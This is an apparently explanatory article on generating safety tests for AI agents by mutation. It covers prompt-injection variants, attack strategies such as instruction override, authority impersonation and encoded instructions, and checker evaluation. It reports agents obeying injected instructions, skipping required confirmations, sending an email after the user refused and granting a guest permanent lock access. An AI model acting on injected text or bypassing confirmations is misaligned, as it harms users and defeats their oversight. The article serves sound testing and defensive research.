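# Mutation-based generation of safety tests for AI agents, and how far such tests can be trusted

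## What an agent safety test is and what mutation testing is

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, it can pay a refund or delete a file, so developers test it for unsafe actions as well as unsafe words. Many of these tests start from a harmless office task, called a seed task. The test author adds one danger to it, such as a hostile instruction in a document or an ambiguous order to delete something, and records what the agent does. The altered copy is called a risk-injected variant. When software applies fixed rules to make these changes across many tasks, the practice resembles mutation testing, in which software engineers plant small faults in a program to learn whether its tests would catch them.

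### Agents, tools and harnesses

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-part definition of an agent: a language model that reasons and plans; components that take in text, images and tool results; components that act on the outside world; and memory that persists between interactions.

A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a web search or a bank transfer. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes the tool's name and the details of the call, such as an order number or a dollar amount. Software called the harness reads that text, runs the function and passes the result back to the model. The harness also supplies the model's standing instructions, sets its permissions and manages its memory. Changing any of these can change what the agent does, so a safety result applies to the combination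 of model and harness that was tested.

A shop's support staff might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the support inbox, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends replies, with one tool for each job. The shop has a firm rule that a refund above $100 needs a manager's approval. A careful shop would state this rule in English in the agent's standing instructions, which the model will usually follow but sometimes may not, and also enforce it in the harness with a line of code that blocks any unapproved refund above $100.

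### The parts of a safety test

A safety test for this agent needs a starting environment, a request, and two checkers, one for task completion and one for safety. A checker is a rule, or sometimes another model, that examines a run and returns a verdict. Software testers call it an oracle, and Anthropic calls it a grader in a January 2026 article for engineers.

In the simplest case, the environment contains an inbox, an order database and an empty refund ledger. The inbox has one unread email, from a customer who says a $60 kettle arrived cracked, and the database confirms the purchase. A member of staff asks the agent to deal with the new emails. The completion checker checks for a $60 refund on that order and a reply in the sent folder. The safety checker checks for any refund above $100 without a manager's prior approval and any payment on the wrong order. This is a seed task because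 it contains nothing dangerous yet. It becomes a variant when the author adds something dangerous, such as an instruction in the email to send $900 to another account.

*AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark whose developers made 328 safety cases out of 76 clean workplace tasks, has a compact notation for this step. A clean task is (g, w, d, q), where g is the authorised objective, w the starting environment, d the expected deliverable and q the test for whether the agent delivered it. A safety case is then

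(g, w ⊕ r, d, q, u)

where r is a modification that introduces one main risk and u states what observable evidence would justify a verdict of "unsafe". The sign ⊕ means more than dropping an extra file into a folder: the change has to fit the scene, and it may need supporting files or services to do so. The objective, the deliverable and the completion test stay as they were. That restraint matters, because if the job itself had changed, nobody could tell whether the agent went wrong over the risk or over the new job.

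Keeping q and u separate matters just as much. An agent that never opens the inbox is useless, but a test with only a safety checker would give it a perfect score. Li and colleagues found that safety-only scoring is common among the 40 agent-safety benchmarks they catalogued. With both checkers, the shop can distinguish a refund agent that paid the $60 and ignored the hostile paragraph from one that did nothing because of it. It can also spot an agent that paid the customer correctly and then sent the $900 as well.

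A checker may need both the transcript, which Anthropic defines as the full record of a run, and the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the refund agent, the ledger is better evidence than the reply to the customer. But checking only the final state can miss a breach. If the agent pays $180 and gets approval ten minutes later, the ledger and the approval file both look fine at the end, and only the order of events shows the breach.

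### Attackers, malicious users and the agent's own mistakes

The $900 paragraph is a prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads as part of its work, hoping the agent will obey them as if they came from its user. The attacker here is an outsider. The staff member who made the request wants nothing improper and may never see the email.

A malicious user is a different problem. Suppose an employee tells the agent to refund $900 on a friend's order in nine payments of $100, so that none needs approval. The instruction comes through the proper channel, but the agent should refuse it because of what it asks for. A safety checker that examined each refund separately would miss the problem. Who counts as the user depends on the set-up. In this shop, customers only send email, so their messages are material for the agent to read rather than instructions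 to follow. If they chatted with the agent directly, a dishonest customer would be a malicious user.

An agent can also make harmful mistakes when nobody intends harm. It might pick the wrong one of two orders with similar numbers, or refund a $180 chair in full because the customer sounds desperate. Li and colleagues treat such errors separately from attacks and describe one kind caused by the harness. When a long session fills the model's working memory, the harness may summarise the earlier text to save room, and the summary may omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The refund agent would then carry on without the approval rule.

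Li and colleagues report early failure rates for all three origins. On the AgentHarm benchmark, GPT-4o (2024) completed 48 to 55 percent of the harmful tasks. On InjecAgent, GPT-4 was vulnerable to injected instructions 24 to 47 percent of the time. On ToolEmu, which tests for errors in using tools, even the safest agent failed 23.9 percent of the time. These models are long out of date, and the benchmarks differ too much to rank the three dangers by these figures. The figures do show that agents' own errors were common enough to deserve tests. Yet Li and colleagues found that the field disproportionately tests risks imposed from outside. This may be partly because it is easier to paste hostile text into an email than to induce a lapse of judgement.

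### Mutation testing on one line of code

Mutation testing starts from a different worry, that the tests themselves may be poor. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, their 2011 history of the field, trace the idea to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971. The shop's approval rule, written as code in the harness, is enough to show how it works:

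`needs_approval = amount > 100`

Suppose the shop's programmer has two tests. A refund of $40 should need no approval, and a refund of $250 should need it. The line passes both. Now change "above 100" to "100 or above":

`needs_approval = amount >= 100`

The altered program is a mutant, and the rule that produced it (replace one comparison sign with another) is a mutation operator. The mutant differs from the original only for a refund of exactly $100, which requires approval in the mutant but not in the original. A test suite kills a mutant when at least one test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. The two existing tests do not kill this mutant, because both programs pass them, so they would also have missed the error if a programmer had typed the wrong sign.

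Jia and Harman describe the full procedure. The tester first runs the tests on the original program and fixes the program if any test fails. The tester then makes a set of mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. The table shows whether a refund needs approval under the original line and under each of five mutants.

| Version of the rule | $40 | $250 | $100 | $101 |
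|---|---|---|---|---|
| `amount > 100` (original) | no | yes | no | yes |
| `amount >= 100` | no | yes | yes | yes |
| `amount < 100` | yes | no | no | no |
| `amount > 1000` | no | no | no | no |
| `amount > 200` | no | yes | no | no |
| `abs(amount) > 100` | no | yes | no | yes |

The last mutant ignores a minus sign in front of the amount. Since the shop never issues a negative refund, no test could distinguish this mutant from the original. Testers call such a mutant equivalent and exclude it from the mutation score, which is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent ones. The denominator here is therefore four.

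The tests at $40 and $250 kill `amount < 100` and `amount > 1000` but miss the other two mutants, for a score of 2/4, or 50 percent. A suite with tests at $100 and $101 kills all four and scores 100 percent. Both suites have two tests and run the program's single line, so a tool that only recorded which lines ran would rate them equal. Their mutation scores differ because the score depends on whether the tests would expose a mistake.

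Mutation testing is used in industry, and language models now write some of the mutants. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks a model to write typical bugs that would cause a privacy violation, then to write tests that fail on the buggy version and pass on the correct one. From 10,795 classes (units of program code), the system produced 9,095 mutants and 571 new tests. Meta would have discarded 277 of those tests if it had kept only tests that ran previously untested lines of code. In trials on the company's messaging apps, engineers accepted 73 percent of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36 percent relevant to privacy.

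### The two hypotheses

A program could contain far more faults than anyone could plant. The case for planting only small ones rests on two hypotheses from the paper that introduced mutation testing, *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). The first, now called the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers have "one great advantage that is almost never exploited": "they create programs that are ..." Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021) point out in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* that the 1978 paper gave no proof of this.

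The other hypothesis, the coupling effect, is that if test data separates a correct program from every version with only simple errors, it "is so sensitive that it also implicitly distinguishes more complex errors", in the founders' words.

Two years later, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) stated these ideas mathematically in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Let P be the program, f the function it ought to compute, and Φ the set of programs close to P. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that either P or some member of Φ computes f. Suppose that P gives the right answer on every test input, and that every member of Φ that behaves differently from P gives a different answer from P on at least one of those inputs. Under this hypothesis, P is correct. If P were wrong, some member Q of Φ would compute f, and Q's answer would differ from P's on at least one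 test input. P's answer on that input would then be wrong, which contradicts the assumption that P passes every test.

Testers usually can't run every member of Φ, so they run a small subset, the mutants closest to P. Budd and colleagues pose the coupling effect as the question of whether test data that distinguishes P from the mutants in this subset also distinguishes it from the rest of Φ. Under the competent programmer hypothesis, the correct program is close to P, and if the coupling effect holds, testers don't need to check most of Φ.

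Both claims are about programs that people write. A language model's behavior comes from training, and it is unclear what it would mean for that behavior to be "close to correct."

### From a program's code to its environment

Security testers have also planted faults outside the code. In *Testing for Software Vulnerability Using Environment Perturbation* (2000), Du and Mathur argued that most security flaws come from how a program interacts with its environment. For example, a programmer assumes that a file belongs to the person running the program, or that a network message has a sensible length, and an attacker makes that assumption false. They therefore left the code unchanged and put faults into files, inputs and network messages. If a fault led to a breach of security policy, the program had failed to tolerate it. Du and Mathur based the faults on patterns in a database of known vulnerabilities,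 because random inputs would have made the number of tests unmanageable.

One of the programs Du and Mathur tested was turnin, a 1,310-line program that students at Purdue University had used to submit coursework since 1993. They identified eight points where it interacted with its environment, made 41 perturbations there and saw nine security violations. They did not count all nine as weaknesses. One required someone to tamper with a configuration file that the system always protects, so they judged it reasonable for the programmers to trust that file. Another was serious because a student could put "../" in front of a file name and get a teaching assistant's login file overwritten. The university patched the program. The hostile paragraph in the refund agent's inbox is a planted fault of the same kind, and it raises the same question of whether anyone could really put it there.

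Ennahbaoui and El Hajji (2013), in *Mutation Analysis for Security*, went back to altering the application, this time to judge security tests. A penetration test (a scripted attempt to break in) may fail because the system is secure or because the script is bad. To find out whether the script is bad, they propose running it against mutants of the application that lack some protection, such as a check on user input, or whose access rules permit something the original prohibited. They disqualify a script that cannot break into any of the mutants. They ran no experiments, and their standard is lenient, since a script qualifies by breaking into a single mutant.

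To do the same with the refund agent, a tester could delete the approval rule from its instructions, run the whole safety suite, and check whether any test reports an unsafe refund. If the weakened agent pays out $250 without asking anyone and no test reports it, the suite is at fault.

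## Choosing what to change: the task, the agent or the record of a run

In the refund example, the $900 paragraph changes the task, and deleting the approval rule changes the agent. A tester can also leave both alone and edit the record of a finished run to see whether the safety checker detects the change. People call all three mutation, but each measures something different.

### The refund agent in three tests

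An unsafe payment counts against the agent when the $900 paragraph is in the inbox. After deleting the approval rule from a copy of the agent, the shop hopes to see an unsafe refund, because the copy is faulty and the tests should show it. If every test gives the same result on the original and the copy, the suite has failed to detect the missing rule.

To test the checker, the shop starts with the record of a correct run, in which the agent looked up a $180 order, asked a manager for approval, received it, paid, and wrote to the customer. The shop then copies the record and deletes only the approval request and the manager's answer from the copy. The checker should pass the original and flag the copy.

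| | Changing the task | Changing the agent | Changing the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | the agent | the agent | the record of a correct run |
| Test | the variant and its checker | each task in the suite and its checker | the checker |
| Mutant | none, since the variant is an input | a copy of the agent with one fault | a copy of the record with one fault |
| Kill | none; the tester counts unsafe runs | at least one test gives a different result on the copy | the checker flags the copy and passes the original |
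| Result | unsafe-run rate | mutation score | detection rate, corrected for false alarms |
| What it measures | the agent | the suite | the checker |

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) make the same distinction between the first two columns. They write that prompt-injection benchmarks manipulate a model's input to provoke unsafe output, whereas their own method alters the system itself to evaluate its tests.

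### Why a variant is a test input

Testers were changing inputs to find bugs long before there were AI agents. *Mutation Analysis* (Gopinath, Görz and Groce, 2022) describes fuzzing as running a program on many generated inputs and checking for crashes or other surprising behavior. Some fuzzers start from a few sample inputs, alter one, perhaps by a single byte, and keep the alterations that produce something interesting. Testers call these mutation fuzzers, although they change only the inputs and not the program under test.

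Data mutation is closer to the risk-injected variant than fuzzing is, since random bytes would rarely produce a plausible customer email. In *Generating Structurally Complex Test Cases By Data Mutation*, Shan and Zhu (2009) tried this method, whose operators turn seed test cases into "mutant test cases", on an automated modelling tool. According to *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021), data mutation differs from fuzzing because engineers design the operators to give meaningful, realistic cases, while a fuzzer makes random changes without first checking that they make sense. *Generating Test Cases by an Innovative Way*, another paper on data mutation, states that the method "is not a test adequacy measurement."

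The same goes for the unsafe-run rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. *AgentS4D* divides unsafe runs by all runs and reports 4,461/6,560, or 68 percent. Those runs came from 20 combinations of harness and model. Among the runs that completed their task, the unsafe share ranged from 50 to 93 percent across the combinations. All 20 faced the same cases, so the quality of the suite cannot explain the spread.

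A single rate is also hard to interpret as a measure of the suite's quality. A low rate may mean that the agent is careful or that the attacks are weak, and a high rate may mean that the agent is reckless or that the checker flags everything.

### Two suites with the same unsafe-run rate

Suppose the shop states its approval rule only in the agent's instructions and has two suites of ten variants each. In the email suite, each variant is an email that hides a differently worded instruction to send $60 to a stranger's account. The agent obeys two of them. The mixed suite keeps five of those emails, including the two the agent obeyed. In the other five variants, a customer with an honest claim for $150 to $250 begs to get the money today, without waiting for a manager. The agent asks for approval in all five. Both suites have an unsafe-run rate of 2/10.

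The shop now makes four copies of the agent and plants one fault in each. To keep the example simple, each version behaves the same way every time it runs a given test. The table shows how many runs out of ten were unsafe.

| Version of the agent | Email suite | Mixed suite |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 |
| Approval rule deleted | 2 | 7 |
| Approval limit typed as $1,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Warning not to obey emails deleted | 8 | 4 |
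| Order lookup confuses similar numbers | 2 | 2 |

The email suite kills one mutant of four and the mixed suite kills three, so their mutation scores are 25 and 75 percent. Neither suite contains two orders with similar numbers, so the faulty lookup survives both. A shop that saw only the two unsafe-run rates would have no reason to prefer one suite over the other.

*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) gives an upper limit on how far a fault can lower a suite's pass rate. The limit is b/N, where N is the number of tests in the suite and b is the number that the original agent passes and the fault can affect. For the deleted approval rule, the limit is 0/10 in the email suite and 5/10 in the mixed suite. The shop could have calculated both before planting any faults.

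Comparing averages before and after a change can also mislead. When Yadav removed one tool from a retail agent, all six previously passing tasks that needed the tool failed. Yet total passes rose from 20 to 21 out of 48, because passes on unrelated tasks drifted upward by more than six. A tester looking for a kill therefore has to compare results test by test.

### Editing the record to test the checker

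An agent mutant can survive either because no test provoked the fault or because a test did and the checker missed it. Gopinath and colleagues use the term "immortal" for mutants that a weak checker can never catch. For example, a checker that looks only for crashes would always miss a program that gives wrong answers without crashing. Editing the record of a run tests the checker alone, because the tester knows what is wrong with each record and where.

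*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) did this for a refund desk much like the shop's. A script produced correct runs. A second program changed one step in each, for example by skipping the eligibility check, and replayed the altered sequence so that later tool results would agree with the change. This gave 300 faulty records to compare with 100 clean ones. One checker, a model with 8 billion parameters instructed to check every step, flagged 99 percent of the faulty records and all 100 clean ones.

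Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty record with the clean record it came from, using a measure called paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty records flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

For the 8-billion-parameter model, Δ was −0.01. A 14-billion-parameter model given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the records with each of four types of fault. Its Δ was zero for all four because none of those faults changed the reply. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the clean records. But its Δ was still only 0.18 for false promises added to the reply.

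Ordinary mutation testing avoids this problem because the tester first confirms that every test passes on the original program. A model acting as a checker may flag the original too, so a kill should count only if the checker passed the original and flagged the altered copy. *BabelJudge* (2026) instead has the judge compare a correct run with a degraded one and pick the better. This removes the problem of a checker that flags everything, but a checker in daily use seldom has a correct run to compare with.

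Edited records also show which kinds of error a checker misses, which an average would hide. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in records of agents working with patient files, and made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering fields, that a good checker should ignore. The benchmark's own grader caught 91 percent of the errors but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A separate rule-based checker caught all 38 but missed all 60 errors in which the agent used the wrong medical code, all of which the grader caught.

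These figures show which errors a checker can catch, but not how many it will catch in real use, because real errors occur in different proportions from planted ones. Mohammadi planted six types of fault in equal numbers, but when a language model controlled the refund agent in 60 runs, all 13 failures that the rules could identify were of one type, stopping too early.

### The case for calling variants mutants

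A reasonable argument for the looser usage is that it is hard to say where an agent ends. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines a mutation operator as a function that turns one agent into another by changing a single component. One of the operators puts misleading information into a tool's description, but *AgentS4D* treats a hostile tool description as a change to the task. Memory is just as hard to classify, because a false note in the agent's saved memory could be a fault in the harness or a trap in the environment.

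A tester can avoid the dispute by treating the agent and its environment as one system, and *AgentS4D* does evaluate the harness, model and task environment together. A variant is then a mutant, because it is the same system with one small change. The safety checks are the tests. They all pass on the seed task, and any check that fails on the variant kills it.

This is coherent, but the unsafe-run rate is still not a mutation score. Suppose the shop runs ten variants. The agent ignores the planted risk in six and does something unsafe in four, and the checker reports three of the four. The shop's measured unsafe-run rate is 3/10. In the six safe runs, the system did exactly what it did on the seed task, so no check on its actions could tell those variants from the seed. The six variants are therefore equivalent mutants, which a mutation score leaves out, so the score is 3/4.

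That figure is the share of unsafe runs that the checks report, so it measures how well the checks work. If the agent had ignored all ten risks, there would be no unsafe runs and the score would be 0/0. The shop would also need another way to learn about the fourth unsafe run, such as having a person read the records. A tester who edits a record to add a fault knows about the fault from the start.

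### Which parts of the theory carry over

On the one-system reading, the concepts of operators, kills and equivalence all apply to variants. So does comparison with an unchanged original, which helps show whether the planted risk caused the unsafe act or the agent would have done it anyway. Whether the coupling effect also applies, so that checks that catch single risks also catch combinations of them, is an open question. The answer cannot be inferred from evidence about faults in ordinary programs.

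The argument that Budd and colleagues gave for a program's correctness applies only if the mutants are versions of the program that somebody might have meant to write, so it requires agent mutants. An agent with a $1,000 approval limit qualifies, since the shop might have intended that limit and typed $100 by mistake. Adding a hostile paragraph to an inbox does not produce another version of anything the shop meant to build. Even for agent mutants, the argument applies most naturally to the parts that people write, such as instructions and permissions.

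Unsafe verdicts also rest on a different comparison from kills. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (2016) distinguishes comparing a mutant with the original program from comparing it with a correct one, meaning the specification. A kill is a difference from the original, whereas a safety checker compares a variant's run with the shop's rules and doesn't need the seed run.

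Predictions about future faults need agent mutants too. Bhardwaj derives a lower bound on the chance that a suite will detect a real regression, meaning a change that makes the agent worse:

P(detection) ≥ τ(1 − e^(−δ/δ₀))

Here τ is the mutation score, δ is the size of the regression's effect on behavior, and δ₀ is a scale set by the average effect of one planted fault. With a score of 0.75 and δ equal to δ₀, the bound is about 0.47. The derivation assumes the coupling effect, so the bound is only as reliable as that assumption. An unsafe-run rate cannot replace τ, because in the shop's two suites the same rate of 20 percent went with mutation scores of 25 and 75 percent.

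### A rule for choosing

A tester should change the task to find failures in an agent, the agent to judge a test suite, and the record of a run to judge a checker. These methods can be combined. Gopinath and colleagues recommend planting faults in programs to evaluate fuzzers, which work by changing inputs. A tester can likewise plant faults in an agent to evaluate a suite of risk-injected task variants.

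A team that plans to do all three should test the checker first, because the other two results depend on it. With the checker that Ghafouri tested, an agent could skip every required laboratory check and still pass every task. A mutant agent with that fault would go undetected even if the tasks were well chosen.

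## Turning ordinary tasks into risk-injected variants

Once a team has a checker it trusts, it can start writing variants. For each one, it must decide where the risk enters, how the risk could influence the agent, which harm could result, and what will count as evidence of unsafe behavior. *AgentS4D* is a useful example to follow from start to finish because it gives its rules for each step and starts with tasks that other people had written.

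### Choosing the seed tasks

The developers took 76 tasks from Workspace-Bench, a collection of office jobs in which an agent receives a role, a folder of files and a document to produce. They used all 54 tasks in its easy set and picked 22 harder ones where a risk would fit naturally. Easy tasks make sense because an agent that fails partway through may never reach the risk, but the results may not hold for long, difficult jobs.

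Every seed produced at least one variant, and some produced several. With a number i for the seed task and j for the variant, the formula given earlier becomes

(gᵢ, wᵢ ⊕ rᵢⱼ, dᵢ, qᵢ, uᵢⱼ)

For each variant j, the author writes only a new risk r_j and a new unsafe condition u_j. The objective g, starting environment w, deliverable d and completion test q come from the seed.

Results from variants of the same task are not independent. If agents find one set of files confusing, they may do worse on every variant built on those files. The developers therefore estimated margins of error by resampling whole tasks rather than single runs.

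### Where the risk enters

*AgentS4D* has six entry points, places where risky material can first reach the agent. The table gives the number of variants for each and a possible equivalent in the shop.

| Entry point | Variants | Possible equivalent in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Current user message | 55 | A staff request with an extra demand added to it |
| Uploaded file | 85 | A receipt attached to a customer's claim |
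| Web page | 69 | A courier's tracking page |
| External skill | 52 | A downloaded guide to handling refunds |
| Long-term memory | 37 | A saved note about how to treat a customer |
| Tool service | 30 | An outside order-lookup service |

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. A tool service is a program that offers the agent functions to call. The risk may be in the service's description of those functions or in the results it returns.

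The entry-point label depends on what carried the risk to the agent. If the agent opens a malicious receipt with its ordinary file reader, the entry point is the receipt, because nobody has tampered with the file reader.

The user's request stays harmless for five of the six entry points. The sixth is the current message, and variants that use it are harder to interpret because the risky text arrives in the same channel as the real instructions. The test's author must be able to explain why the agent should have obeyed one part of the message and not the other. In the shop, the $100 approval rule would explain this.

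Six entry points do not cover everything an agent reads. Kuang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use nine in *EvoRiskBench*, including messages from other agents and subtasks that one agent hands to another. They found that the eight earlier benchmarks they compared covered these two only partially or not at all. They also asked 20 people to classify 11 scenarios. Agreement was 0.90 on where the risk entered and 0.72 on its effect, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Eleven scenarios is a small sample, but the gap is plausible because one act can often count as several kinds of harm.

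### How the risk works and what it targets

The author next decides how the risky text will try to influence the agent. *AgentS4D* has six strategies, with between 45 and 65 variants each:

- **Instruction override** tells the agent to abandon or replace its task or its rules.
- **Authority impersonation** presents the instruction as coming from someone entitled to give it.
- **Priority manipulation** presents it as urgent or necessary.
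- **Covert embedding** puts it in a part of the material that is easy to overlook.
- **Conditional triggering** makes it apply only when some event occurs.
- **Encoding-based obfuscation** disguises its wording.

The target harm is a separate choice, and it determines which boundary the variant tests.

| Target harm | Variants | What the agent would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 39 | Disclose private data or credentials |
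| Destructive action | 36 | Delete, corrupt or overwrite data |
| Internal reconnaissance | 49 | List folders, machines or security settings the task does not need |
| Privilege escalation | 27 | Try to gain extra system rights or escape isolation |
| Goal hijacking | 44 | Serve the attacker's objective instead of the user's |
| Unauthorized access | 50 | Read or change something outside the task's authority |
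| Compliance bypass | 23 | Break a company, legal or platform rule |
| Uncontrolled external communication | 35 | Contact an outside service without permission |
| Persistent contamination | 25 | Save something harmful that can affect later work |

Each variant has one main harm. If an agent opens a customer's file to email it to a stranger, the harm is data leakage, and opening the file is a step toward that harm. A second harm counts only if the checker looks for it separately and has separate evidence of it.

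Six entry points, six strategies and nine harms make 324 combinations. The benchmark has 328 variants, which is close to 324 only by coincidence. Some combinations have several variants and others have none, because the developers built a combination only when it suited the task and would leave evidence a checker could find.

### Fixing the checker before the run

The test writer specifies the risk and its unsafe condition together. In *AgentS4D*, the condition is a list of signals, such as a protected value appearing in the finished document or a message reaching an outside address. A program on the host machine checks for these signals after the agent has finished, and the agent never sees the program or its result. Fixing the list in advance stops testers from deciding what counts as unsafe after seeing a strange run.

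The protected values are synthetic, so no real person's data can leak. This also makes leaks easier to trace, because an invented salary that appears in the agent's document almost certainly came from the planted table.

The evidence needed to count a run as unsafe depends on the type of harm. A leak usually counts only if the data appears in an output or reaches an outside service. For reconnaissance, privilege escalation and unauthorized access, an attempt is enough, even if the system blocks it. The benchmark's unsafe-run rate therefore includes both attempts and harm that occurred.

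The developers list four checks on each variant: its file structure, whether the risk fits the task and leaves the objective intact, whether the variant runs, and whether its unsafe signals are sound. They kept automated evidence only for the file structure and for their software's ability to read all 328 packages. For evidence that every objective survived the change, readers must rely on the developers' own review, for which they give no error rate.

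### Three variants of one onboarding task

Source task 83 asks the agent to help a logistics manager combine four policy files into a code-of-conduct manual for new employees. The developers made nine variants of it and describe three in detail.

In variant 064, the risk enters through an uploaded file. The developers added a memo written as if it had the authority of the human resources department, and a table of invented personal data. The boundary is data leakage, so the run is unsafe if the protected data appears in the manual, or if the agent emails it or writes to an unauthorized address.

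In variant 238, a note that introduces the workspace now links to a web page the testers control, and a secondary comment on that page contains a request for details about the system. The harm is internal reconnaissance, and the checker looks for those details in the manual.

In variant 276, the agent receives an external helper skill with an encoded companion file that points to documents unrelated to the manual. The checker looks for material from those documents, because the task doesn't authorize the agent to use them.

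All three variants keep the manager's request and the original completion test. That test requires only a nonempty document in the right place, so a manual that omitted one of the four policies would pass.

The variants also show that the operation written as ⊕ can involve much more than inserting a risk. Variant 238 has one risk, but to make it fit the scene the developers replaced the introductory note, built a web page and added three reference files. A tester who wanted to know whether the hostile comment caused the unsafe behavior would need another version with the same changes but a harmless comment.

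### What happened in 6,560 runs

In July 2026, the developers ran all 328 variants once on each of 20 agents, made by combining four harnesses with five models. The harnesses were Hermes, OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex. Two of the models were American (GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three were Chinese (Qwen3.7-Plus, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro).

| Verdict | Runs | Runs that completed the task | Share completed |
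|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4,461 | 4,344 | 97.4% |
| Safe | 1,971 | 1,794 | 91.0% |
| Inconclusive | 128 | 11 | 8.6% |

Overall, 68.0 percent of runs were unsafe, but the rate ranged from 46 to 90 percent across the 20 agents. The harness affected the rate even when the model stayed the same. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was unsafe in 77 percent of runs with Claude Code and 90 percent with Codex. Rates also differed by entry point, which bears on whether one kind of test can substitute for another.

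Unsafe runs completed the task slightly more often than safe ones. Some agents may have stayed safe only because they stopped early. The completion tests in *AgentS4D* range from checking that a file exists to checking its content, so the 97.4 percent completion rate does not measure the quality of the work. But it shows that a user who looked only for the finished document would usually have noticed nothing wrong.

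The experiment did not include runs of the 76 unmodified tasks, so we don't know how often agents would have triggered an unsafe signal without the planted risk. This hardly matters for leaks of invented data, because the original tasks did not contain that data. It matters more for reconnaissance, since an agent might list folders or system details unprompted. The developers recorded whether each agent encountered the planted risk, which helps to identify variants that tested nothing.

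### Hostile or innocent risks

Every variant in *AgentS4D* assumes an attacker. Two other designs look for failures that need none, and both work by changing the user's request.

*INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the documentation of an agent's tools. For each detail a tool needs, such as a date or an amount, the system, since renamed TAI3, sorts possible requests into three classes. A valid request contains everything the agent needs, and the agent should carry it out. An invalid request asks for something the tool cannot do, and the agent should reject or question it. An underspecified request leaves out something essential, and the agent should ask for clarification.

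The system divides each class into narrower cells, such as different ways of giving a date, and writes one seed task per cell. A language model then rewords the task, and a further query to the model discards any version that no longer means the same thing. Running the agent on every remaining version would be slow, so a small model first ranks them by

score(u′) = Σₖ log P(Iₖ | u′, I₁, …, Iₖ₋₁)

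Here u′ is the reworded request, and I₁, I₂ and so on are the pieces of text that spell out the intended action. The score is low when the small model cannot easily infer the intended action from the request. The system tries the low-scoring versions first.

Feng, Xu and colleagues applied this to 80 tool functions with 233 parameters, in finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. With five attempts per cell, they found at least one error in 46 to 85 percent of cells, depending on the domain, the class of request and which of three models they tested. A simpler method, in which the model just kept revising its own requests, did 0.7 to 19.5 points worse.

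A cell was counted if even one of five attempts had an error, and many of the errors were harmless, so these figures are not rates of unsafe runs. The three models are also now old. Still, some of the errors matter for safety. In one case, a user asked for a guest to have weekly access through a smart lock. The lock did not support weekly access, and the agent gave the guest permanent access.

*No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent follows the safety rules written into its own skills. Its system, SEFZ, has 16 operators in four families. The table lists these families after TAI3's three classes of request.

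| Operator | Design | What changes in the request | Boundary it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid request | TAI3 | Only the wording | The agent does what the user asked |
| Invalid request | TAI3 | It asks for something the tool cannot do | The agent refuses or warns |
| Underspecified request | TAI3 | An essential detail is missing | The agent asks before acting |
| Confirmation weakening | SEFZ | The user's reply to a confirmation question is unclear | Only a clear yes counts as approval |
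| Precondition skipping | SEFZ | The user implies that a required step is unnecessary or already done | The step still happens |
| Action reframing | SEFZ | The user describes a restricted act in other words | The rule covers the act itself |
| Resource redirection | SEFZ | A value or destination falls just outside a stated limit | The limit holds |

SEFZ turns each rule into a pattern with a source, a sink and a gate. For the rule "deletes require user confirmation", the source is the user's request, the sink is a deletion and the gate is a confirmation. A run breaks the rule if a chain of connected events leads from the request to the deletion with no confirmation in between. Like the unsafe conditions in AgentS4D, the pattern exists before the run, but a language model labels the events it refers to.

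Li, Wen and colleagues began with all 13,433 skills in the OpenClaw marketplace and kept the 402 that could run, contained explicit safety rules and handled sensitive resources. The agent broke at least one rule in 120 of them, or 29.9 percent. In 26 deployed skills, the violations were previously unknown and relevant to security. One smart-home skill required confirmation before unlocking a door, but the agent unlocked it on a plain request. The skill's confirmation prompt waited for keyboard input that an agent does not have, and a second command skipped the check. With another skill, the agent sent an email after the user had refused to approve it.

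SEFZ broke 29.9 percent of the skills at least once, but this figure does not measure how often requests go wrong. The system tried up to 50 inputs per skill, ran each input three times and merged the three records. The developers merged the records to capture the worst case, but doing so could in principle connect events that never occurred in the same run.

Even in a test described as having "no attacker", the user may claim to have authority or say that somebody else has already agreed. An honest owner and a liar could type the same words, so it is better to judge the agent by whether it had enough evidence to act, whoever was asking.

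Innocent variants are easier to justify than hostile ones because they need only a request that a real user might make. A hostile variant is relevant only if somebody could actually put the risk where the test puts it, which is why Du and Mathur dismissed the violation that depended on a protected configuration file. The refund shop needs both kinds, and it could begin with an innocent variant in which a customer who has two chairs on one order asks for a refund on "the chair".

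### Templates or model-written text

The best direct comparison comes from a trial that Li, Wen and colleagues ran on 50 skills. SEFZ found violations in 17 skills when a language model wrote the changed requests, and in 8 when the requests came from a fixed set of paraphrase templates. This was a single trial on a small sample, but the result is easy to believe because fixed templates are not tailored to what a particular skill does.

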